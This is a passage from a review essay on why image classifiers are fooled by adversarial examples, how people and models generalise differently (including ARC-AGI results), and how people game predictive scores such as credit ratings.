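Szegedy and colleagues compare adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A number picked at random from the number line is almost certainly not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number. Similarly, adversarial examples may be so improbable that they never appear in a test set, yet lie very close to nearly every image in it.

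Adversarial examples can also fool networks they weren't made for. The researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the digit images. They made adversarial changes for one network, enlarged them to a standard deviation of 0.1, and tested the changed images on the other. The second network misclassified 43% of them, compared with about 3% when the researchers added random noise of the same size.

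### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer a simple explanation. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and in a common format the smallest possible change to each is 1/255 of the full range. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01. If every value changes by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

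150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the score is the log odds of "cat", that is enough to raise the probability from 5% to 95%.

Random noise doesn't do this because its effects mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size and each value goes up or down by 1/255 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.015. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that such noise moves the score at least half as far as the deliberate change is less than 1 in 10^8000.

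Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. They also show that transparent models are vulnerable. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. Anyone can print this model's weights as a picture, and the most damaging change follows directly from those weights. But to a person, that change doesn't look related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

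Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that classifiers fooled by adversarial examples have not learned the concepts that determine the correct label, and they compare the classifiers to a Potemkin village. Their arithmetic explains how tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on the output, but it doesn't establish this conclusion, because the weights might still reflect real information about the classes that people don't notice.

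### Features that predict but that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the weights do reflect such information. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is positive, so that it correlates with the label.
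- It is robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] is also positive, where the minimum is over all permitted changes δ. The correlation survives even the worst change to each input.
- It is useful but non-robust if it correlates with the label and permitted changes can destroy or reverse the correlation.

In an invented example with two independent inputs, the first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each input alone identifies the class 84% of the time, so they are equally useful. If each input can be changed by up to 0.2, the first remains useful, but the second's average can shift from +0.1 to −0.1, making it indicate the wrong class.

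Training a model only for accuracy does not discourage it from using the second input. The most accurate rule uses both inputs and is right 92% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 44% under the worst permitted changes. A rule that uses only the first input is right 84% of the time normally, and its accuracy falls only to 79% under attack.

To test whether real images contain features like the second input, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets whose labels look wrong to people. They altered ordinary images slightly until a standard network assigned each one to a chosen target class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that is plainly of a cat might therefore be labelled "deer". In one version they chose each target at random, and in the other they chose it according to the true class, so that, for example, every cat was labelled "deer".

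They trained networks from scratch on these sets and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets fixed by true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

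In the training set for the last row, every image is labeled as something other than what a person sees in it. A network that learned only from the visible content would call cats "deer" in the test and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also helps to classify ordinary images.

In a companion experiment, the researchers removed non-robust features by reconstructing each training image so that it kept the features used by a robust network, while its other features were unrelated to the label. Ordinary training on these images produced networks that were accurate and also fairly resistant to attack. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard network's features, the networks were accurate but had almost no resistance.

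Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist partly because images contain patterns that predict the label well but that people can't perceive. A network can use these patterns as readily as it uses ears or a tail. These patterns differ from shortcuts such as the grass behind a cow, which a person can see and recognise as irrelevant.

This matters for interpretability because an explanation of a network that relies on these patterns can't be both accurate and meaningful to people. Ilyas and colleagues warn that explanation methods which favour human-looking results may hide features the network uses. There is therefore as much reason to be suspicious of a tidy saliency map of a standard network as to be reassured by it.

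### Objections and the reply

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the experiment with the wrong-looking labels, so the dispute was mostly about how to interpret the result.

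Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the alterations contain faint traces of robust features, such as a deer's shape. After training on the set with random targets, a linear model restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, well above chance, so this leakage explains part of that set's success. On the set with fixed targets, the same test gave 6.8%, below chance, so leakage can't account for the 43.7%.

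*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes adversarial examples that fooled one network but transferred to a new network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard examples. Networks trained on these examples learned nothing useful from the alterations and scored 2.5% on ordinary images, compared with 23.7% for networks trained on standard examples. So some adversarial examples reflect errors peculiar to one network. The original effect also seems to vary in strength. Even when trained on standard adversarial examples, Nakkiran's network gave answers that followed the visible content more often (40.4%) than the hidden features (23.7%).

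Nakkiran also created a dataset in which non-robust features could not cause adversarial examples. Each image was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. A simple rule could classify the images correctly even after very large changes to them. But a network trained until it fitted even the wrong labels classified almost every test image differently after an alteration of 0.01. Stopping the training early produced a robust network. Overfitting can therefore cause adversarial examples, although it doesn't explain the ones that transfer between networks trained on different images.

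Other criticism concerns the definitions. Nakkiran calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a feature that mixes a robust, useful signal with a fragile, useless one. This feature would count as useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part predicts nothing.

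Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree that the theory allows such mixtures but argue that the fixed-target experiment rules them out as an explanation. Altering the mixture would change only its useless part. The useful part would still be paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on these images would fail on ordinary ones. This is a good answer for the experiment, but the field still lacks a satisfactory general definition.

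They also say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the data alone cause them. They claim that fixing bugs will not be enough, since networks would still learn fragile but useful patterns. This claim is weaker than the original paper's title suggests, but the evidence supports it well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", the blind spots of one particular set of weights.

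Eric Wallace's contribution to the discussion raises a different doubt, that a network trained on another network's labels may simply be copying what the first one learned. Wallace found that networks can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, or from its labels for unrelated images. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this restates their own hypothesis. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass "frog", a second network can learn the association from that label. The second network will do well on real frogs only if green backgrounds also go with frogs in real images.

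Two later papers question how alien or useful these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, informative parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter standard of usefulness, that features should be enough for learning good general representations of images, and concludes that non-robust features do not meet it.

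### Superposition and geometry

A newer group of explanations looks at how networks store what they learn. Networks seem to represent many features, such as "has fur", as directions in the space of their activations. If a layer has d dimensions, only d directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

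aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all features other than j. The sum is interference from other features. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each. A natural image might activate two of them at a strength of 1, which adds 0.2. An altered image that activates all 100 at a strength of only 0.1 adds 1.0, as much as if the feature itself were present.

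Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. They trained toy networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became more vulnerable. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. They also found indirect signs of the same effect in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. The activations of its robust versions were easier to separate into individual features, and adversarial images activated up to 2.8 times as many features in its last layer as ordinary images did.

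In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) removed the compression by giving a toy network as many dimensions as classes, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the pattern calculated from the overlaps. Correlations in the training data also affected how networks arranged their features. Networks trained on uncorrelated data arranged them differently from one another, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. The transfer rate rose to 98% with strongly correlated data, which led to nearly identical arrangements.

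The evidence from realistic image classifiers is weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues forced ten CIFAR-10 classes through a two-dimensional layer, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. They therefore describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Superposition may matter more often than expected from these figures, because common training settings can compress a network without a deliberate bottleneck. In one series of experiments, stronger regularisation reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

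*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values. For a standard network, the set for a class such as "cat" varies in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. The network's set fills so much of the space of possible images that any image is likely to be close to it. Most images in the set look like noise to people.

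Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer dimensions in the sets of images they assigned to a class. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that one causes the other, since training a network to resist attacks may change both. The finding also partly restates the problem. If every photograph has a close neighbour that the network calls a cat, the "cat" images must be spread widely through the space, but this doesn't explain why the network learned such a set.

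| Account | Why a small change can succeed | Main evidence | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sums (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Many tiny effects add up | Even logistic regression is vulnerable | Whether the weights reflect real information |
| Non-robust features (Ilyas and colleagues) | It alters patterns that really predict the label | Networks learn from images with wrong-looking labels | Why some adversarial examples teach nothing |
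| Bugs (Nakkiran) | It exploits one network's errors | Some examples neither transfer nor teach anything | Why most standard examples do transfer |
| Superposition (Gorton and Lewis, Stevinson and colleagues) | It activates many overlapping features | Toy networks without compression resist attacks | How much it matters in full-size networks |
| Geometry (Salvatore and colleagues) | Each class's set of images comes close to every image | More robust networks have smaller sets | Why the sets are so large |

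### What would separate the explanations

These accounts are largely compatible. Testing whether adversarial examples transfer between networks helps identify bugs, because an error specific to one network should not affect another. It doesn't help distinguish non-robust features from superposition, since networks trained on similar data are likely to share both.

A better experiment would vary the data and the compression separately. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy data, every input is real evidence for its class, so the vulnerability came from compression rather than from fragile features. A second condition would do the opposite, using data that contain a useful but fragile feature and a network with room to store every feature separately. If superposition fully explained the vulnerability, this network should resist attacks. The two-input example suggests that it would not, because a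 rule with two inputs needs almost no compression and still fails.

In realistic networks, researchers would need to vary the amount of superposition while keeping the data and ordinary accuracy the same, then measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this. Stevinson and colleagues' bottlenecks come closer, but in their main CIFAR-10 networks the tightest bottleneck also reduced ordinary accuracy from 89% to 59%.

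### Adversarial training and its price

The best-studied defence is adversarial training, which tries to minimise the worst-case error. Developers repeatedly alter the training examples to make the network fail, then adjust it to classify the altered versions correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form on handwritten digits and reduced a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes left the error rate between 86% and 90%. On this easy task, adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered examples.

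Making a model robust to adversarial examples usually lowers its accuracy on harder tasks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with standard models. The table shows the most robust model on the leaderboard for each of three datasets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images. The permitted change applies to every input value.

| Dataset | Permitted change | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy | Best standard model, ordinary accuracy |
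|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and these records were still current in July 2026. Their robust accuracy is much higher than standard training achieves. One standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined had 94.8% ordinary accuracy and 0% under attack. But the true robust accuracies may be lower than the table shows, because the leaderboard uses a fixed collection of attacks and, as Salvatore and colleagues note, stronger ones may exist.

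Comparing a robust model with the best standard model overstates the performance loss from robustness, because the two may differ in design and training data. When Bunzel compared each robust model with a standard one of the same or a similar design, the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across the study's four tests. For identical designs only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

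Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts such a loss. In the two-input example, giving up the fragile input lowers ordinary accuracy from 92% to 84%. But Gorton and Lewis also predict a loss, since a network that uses less superposition can store fewer features. Making networks larger could help distinguish these explanations, because extra capacity should reduce a loss caused by limited storage but can't replace information that only fragile features provide.

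Resistance to tiny pixel changes is only one kind of robustness. In the *Distill* discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer describe non-robust features as a special case of models relying on superficial correlations, and they urge researchers to study a wider range of distribution shifts. Engstrom and colleagues agree that small pixel changes are a tiny part of what a model should withstand. A high score on a leaderboard that measures resistance to such changes therefore doesn't show that a medical model will work at another hospital.

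### Why robust networks are easier to read

Adversarial training also affects how interpretable a network appears. Many saliency maps are based on the gradient of an output with respect to the input, which measures how strongly each pixel affects that output. Researchers have found that these gradients look more meaningful to people when the network is robust. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that the weights of their adversarially trained network were more localised and easier to interpret.

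Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for data drawn from two normal distributions, and the two-input example illustrates it. The most accurate linear rule weights each input by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the first input and 10 for the second. Its gradient therefore emphasises the second input, although the classes differ ten times as much in the first. Adversarial training acts roughly as if the inputs were noisier than they are. If it added 1 to both variances, the weights would become 0.5 and about 0.1. The gradient would then mostly reflect the difference a person comparing the two classes would notice.

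Even the most robust networks are only partly readable in this sense. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and generated images that each network confidently assigned to a class. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the images for all ten CIFAR-10 classes still looked like noise. For a network with 71%, a few were recognisable, including a horse, a dog and a deer.

The clearer gradients come from a changed network, which uses different features and makes different mistakes. A hospital that deploys a standard classifier therefore can't use maps from a robust one to explain the standard classifier's decisions. To get the more readable maps, it has to deploy the robust classifier and accept any loss of accuracy.

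## Do people generalise better than models, and in what sense?

Lipton's discussion of transferability contains two claims about people: that they have a far richer capacity to generalise than models, and that they wouldn't make the mistakes adversarial examples cause. Lipton cites no experiments on people for either claim. Later researchers ran such experiments, and the results depend on which of three things they measured:

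- accuracy under shift, meaning how often people and models are right on altered or unfamiliar inputs
- error consistency, meaning whether they fail on the same inputs
- cue reliance, meaning whether they use the same features to reach an answer

A model can be as accurate as people but make its errors on different inputs, just as two students can get the same mark with different questions wrong. It can also make errors on the same inputs as people, but for different reasons.

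### Accuracy on distorted images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 image models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes, rotated images and images with added noise. In each of 85,120 trials, a person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. The researchers converted the models' more detailed labels into the same 16 categories.

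The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 image sets. People did better on sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred images and images whose shape and texture came from different objects. The amount of training data made the biggest difference. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did far better than the same kind of network trained on ImageNet's roughly one million.

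The stronger the adversarial training, the worse the networks performed under random distortions, and rotating the images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

So Lipton's first claim no longer holds in general for recognising distorted objects at a glance. People might do better with more than 200 milliseconds, a limit set to make the comparison with simple one-pass networks fair. It is also hard to say how unfamiliar the pictures were, because a training set of hundreds of millions of web images probably includes some greyscale and low-contrast photographs, and most people have seen sketches.

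### Whether people and models miss the same images

Two observers who are both usually right will agree on most images by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measure agreement beyond chance. If observers i and j are right with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of images that both get right or both get wrong is

c_exp = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

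Error consistency compares this with the observed share, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80 of 100 images. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree on 68, which corresponds to a κ of 0. If they agree on 84, κ is 0.5, and if they miss exactly the same images, κ is 1.

On images with conflicting shape and texture, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates, did no better, at 0.066. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so its errors were much more like an ordinary network's than a person's.

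The 2021 experiments found the same gap in more accurate models. The table gives averages over the 17 sets of pictures.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 models and beat people by a large margin overall, but its errors were hardly more human-like than those of AlexNet (2012). CLIP had the most human-like errors. To find out why, researchers retrained ResNet-50 on CLIP's labels and tested a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 design, but neither reproduced CLIP's results. On a newer set of distortions, *LAION-C* (2025) still reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people.

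Networks may agree with one another because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on line drawings. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but the same training data, agreed with a κ of 0.68. Two copies of ResNet-50 trained on different versions of ImageNet agreed with a κ of only 0.10. But on silhouettes the same pairs scored 0.71 and 0.67, so shared data can't be the whole explanation.

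A low κ is harder to interpret when a model is much more accurate than people. Suppose a person is right on 70% of images and a model on 95%. Even if the person also misses every image the model misses, they disagree on 25%. Chance agreement is 68%, so κ can't exceed (0.75 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.22. This limit may partly explain why, in the 2021 results, more accurate models made more human-like errors on the five sets where people did better than models, but not on the other twelve.

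The measure also ignores what the wrong answer was, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a model mistakes it for a lorry, κ counts this as agreement.

### Shape against texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018), the best-known study of cue reliance, tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet. The networks' preference for texture came largely from the training data. After ResNet-50 was trained on images repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture a poor guide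 to the label, its answers matched the shape 81% of the time.

Some later models are closer to people in how much they rely on shape. The 2021 comparison found that models with more training data and adversarially trained models relied more on shape, but none matched people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image models still relied mainly on texture, while models trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape.

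Critics question whether the conflict images measure a preference. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that people recognised the shape in 73% of cases but the texture in only 29%. A person who can't tell that a pattern is elephant skin will not answer "elephant", even if they generally favour texture. In the paper's new images, people recognised the shape 98% of the time and the texture 80%. Another paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), rejects the original conclusion after suppressing individual cues instead of putting them in conflict.

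The percentage can also rise without the model getting better at recognising shapes, because it leaves out answers that match neither cue. A model that named the shape in 20 of 100 images, the texture in 5 and something else in 75 would score 80%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) corrects the score for accuracy and finds that it still rises when the researchers only remove the texture from the background.

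The original experiment still shows that people and standard networks respond very differently to the same pictures. It is weaker evidence of how much either relies on texture in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture usually indicate the same object.

### Showing adversarial images to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested Lipton's second claim in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They designed alterations to fool ten networks at once, and gave the networks an extra first layer that imitated how the eye blurs everything outside the centre of gaze. Each colour value could change by up to 32/255, four times the limit used for CIFAR-10 on the robustness leaderboard.

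Participants saw each picture for about 60 to 70 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The alterations made them choose the class the attackers intended more often. Adding the same alterations upside down had a weaker effect, so a general loss of image quality can't explain the result. The effect was statistically reliable but modest, and such changes affect a standard network far more.

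In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images, many resembling abstract patterns, that networks had confidently labelled as familiar objects. People had to pick the network's label from two options, so guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. They were right 74% of the time when the other option was a random label, and 61% when it was the network's second choice.

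This shows that the labels are not completely arbitrary to people. But people can guess how a machine labelled a pattern without making the same mistake themselves, and the result depends heavily on the images. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found weaker and more variable agreement between people and machines, and none for images made by some well-known methods.

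In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. Each alteration was designed to move a network towards a different class. A typical question was which version looked more like a cat, though neither showed one. People chose the intended version more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2/255.

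The effect was small at that size, but researchers can detect such effects by collecting many answers. With about 2,400 choices, the margin of error shrinks to two percentage points, so even a 52% preference would be distinguishable from guessing. No individual viewer would notice a preference that slight, and participants did not mistake the photograph for a cat.

Lipton's claim therefore holds for the mistakes themselves, at least when people have time to look. But some of the "non-robust" features that networks use, and that Ilyas and colleagues described as imperceptible, apparently have a faint influence on human judgement.

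### Performance, competence and matched tests

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that experiments comparing people with machines should borrow cognitive science's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired has not forgotten the grammar. Likewise, a person may fail to report a tiny change in an image because the eye can't resolve it or because the experimenter offered no suitable answer, rather than because the brain would interpret the change differently from a network.

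Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or choosing tasks that suit both. Elsayed and colleagues took the first approach by adding the eye-like layer, and Zhou and Firestone took the second by restricting people to the network's labels.

Testing people and models under the same conditions is the right way to find out what they have learned, but it can be wrong for deciding which to use. A radiologist doesn't have to read a scan in 200 milliseconds, so a hospital choosing between a radiologist and a model should compare them under the conditions in which each would work.

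### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test what Lipton calls a "rich capacity to generalise" more broadly than recognising a distorted chair does. The researcher François Chollet created the benchmarks, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs them. The first two versions are visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small interactive games without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal.

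ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on efficiency as well as success. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

(human baseline actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among first-time human players who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 0.25. Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%.

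The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By late November the best score was 100%.

| Benchmark | Results for people | Best model score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 60% on average | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 42% of first attempts finished the game | 100% |

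The model scores come from ARC Prize's results page, and the two testers' scores come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 60% figure comes from ARC Prize's website, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that it is unclear which puzzles the figure covers.

The 42% comes from adding up the results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, where people finished 145 of 342 first attempts at the 25 public games. ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people finished each game, though in one game only 2 of 14 did. The 42% isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, which also reward efficiency and partial completion, but it shows that a typical person would fall well short of 100%.

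ARC Prize also says that a score of 100% means matching or beating the median person's efficiency on every level, but the formula doesn't quite guarantee this. In a game with five levels, a model could take twice as many actions as the median person on the first level, reach the maximum on the others, and still score 100%.

Test conditions matter as much here as in the image experiments. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which the same model kept its reasoning and condensed older material. The score on the public games rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, so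 the low score is weak evidence of the model's competence.

Chollet accepts settings of this kind if they are general-purpose and available to all users, but excludes software written for the benchmark. With hand-crafted software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the software's developers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, which supports excluding it.

GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the 100% score with its reasoning retained. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. The retained-reasoning result is the fairer comparison because people remember what they were thinking, and on that result people no longer lead on any of the three benchmarks.

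Success on these games may not extend equally to every new kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of Claude Opus 5, which had nearly quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record in July. On a private collection of puzzle games called Witness, it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The collection's author thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. Much stronger models have since overtaken Opus 5, and this result is a reason to test them on private games, though it isn't evidence that they share its weakness.

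The efficiency score also covers only what happens within a game, and leaves out the examples a model learned from beforehand and a human player's years of experience. People may still need less experience than models to become good at something new, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure that.

### Whether models should generalise like people

Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning generalization between humans and machines*, point out that "generalisation" means different things in different fields. Cognitive scientists usually mean forming abstractions and concepts, whereas machine-learning researchers often mean performing well outside the training distribution. They want the two fields to work together on this, because people and AI systems increasingly work in teams and a mismatch in how they generalise can undermine their cooperation.

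Human-like generalisation can be useful in practice. A person who works with a model has to guess when it will fail, and will guess better if it tends to fail on the cases that people find hard. Sometimes human judgement also defines the right answer. If someone asks a household robot to clear away the rubbish, the robot should decide whether a new object counts as rubbish the way that person would.

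The case is much weaker when the right answer doesn't depend on what people think. A tumour is malignant or benign regardless of what a radiologist sees in the scan. On the 12 sets of distorted pictures where models beat people, a model could match human errors more closely only by making more mistakes. People also generalise from bad cues. A model that imitated the participants in Ludwig and Mullainathan's experiment would learn to count poor grooming against defendants.

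Lipton suggests one sense in which shared errors could justify trusting a model. If the model tends to be wrong only where people are wrong too, handing it control should not be expected to make outcomes worse. But the same condition makes human supervision useless for catching its errors. Suppose a model and a human reviewer are each wrong on 10% of cases. If they are wrong on the same cases, the reviewer catches none of the model's errors. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of cases, and the reviewer has the right answer for nine in ten of the model's mistakes. Using those answers to correct the model still requires a way to decide which of the two is right when they disagree.

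## What happens when using a model changes what it predicts?

People and institutions react to predictions about them, so using a model can cause a distribution shift. A photograph of a cat, by contrast, still shows a cat whatever label a model gives it. Decisions based on the predictions may change the outcomes, as when a hospital sends asthmatics with pneumonia home because a model rates their risk as low. People may also change their own features to get a better score. A test set collected before anyone uses the model can't reveal either problem.

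### Raising a credit score without repaying better

Lipton uses credit scores to show how people can change the features a model relies on. A higher score should mean that a person is more likely to repay a loan. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. One feature is the debt ratio, which compares what a person owes with their credit limit. Someone who owes $2,000 with a $5,000 limit has a ratio of 40%. If the bank raises the limit to $10,000 and the person's spending stays the same, the ratio falls to 20% and the score improves, but the person is no better able to repay. Lipton concludes that gaming the score in this way may invalidate its predictive power, though he doesn't measure the effect.

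Suppose that 50 of 1,000 borrowers with a debt ratio of 20% default, and 100 of another 1,000 with a ratio of 40% default. Banks then double the credit limits of everyone in the 40% group, which lowers their ratio to 20% but doesn't change how many of them default. A lender relying on the old data now expects 100 defaults among the 2,000 borrowers but gets 150.

Suppose instead that the borrowers in the 40% group pay off half their debts, and that owing less cuts their default rate to 5%. The lender then gets the 100 defaults it expected. If the rate falls only to 8%, because part of the original association came from a confounder such as unstable income, there will be 130 defaults.

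Once people start changing their debt ratios, the ratio keeps its full predictive value only if P(default | do(ratio = 20%)) equals P(default | ratio = 20%). The score's transferability therefore depends on the causal effect of changing the ratio. The intervention also needs to be described carefully, because raising the credit limit and paying off debt both lower the ratio, but only paying off debt makes default less likely.

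A readable model doesn't prevent manipulation, because anyone who knows the weights of a logistic regression can work out which change would raise the score most for the least effort. The weights also help a lender notice features that are easy to manipulate, but they don't show how changing a feature would affect repayment.

### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference between gaming and improvement in causal terms. People improve if their response to a score raises the true outcome, and they game the score if their response changes only the prediction. The improvement that a score f produces is

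I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, applicants who write more of it in response will improve. If good engineers tend to write more of it without improving by doing so, the extra code will raise an applicant's score but not their skill. Records of past applicants could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

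Miller, Milli and Hardt prove that designing scores to reward improvement requires causal knowledge. They consider a hypothetical method that finds such a score whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure. If two variables, A and B, have a direct causal link of unknown direction, the method can search for a score that will improve B when people can change only A. Finding one would show that A affects B, and failure would show that B affects A. Repeating this for every link would give the direction of every arrow in the causal diagram. Observational data generally can't determine all these directions, so no method can always succeed with such data alone. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect, which is true of a broad class of causal models but not all.

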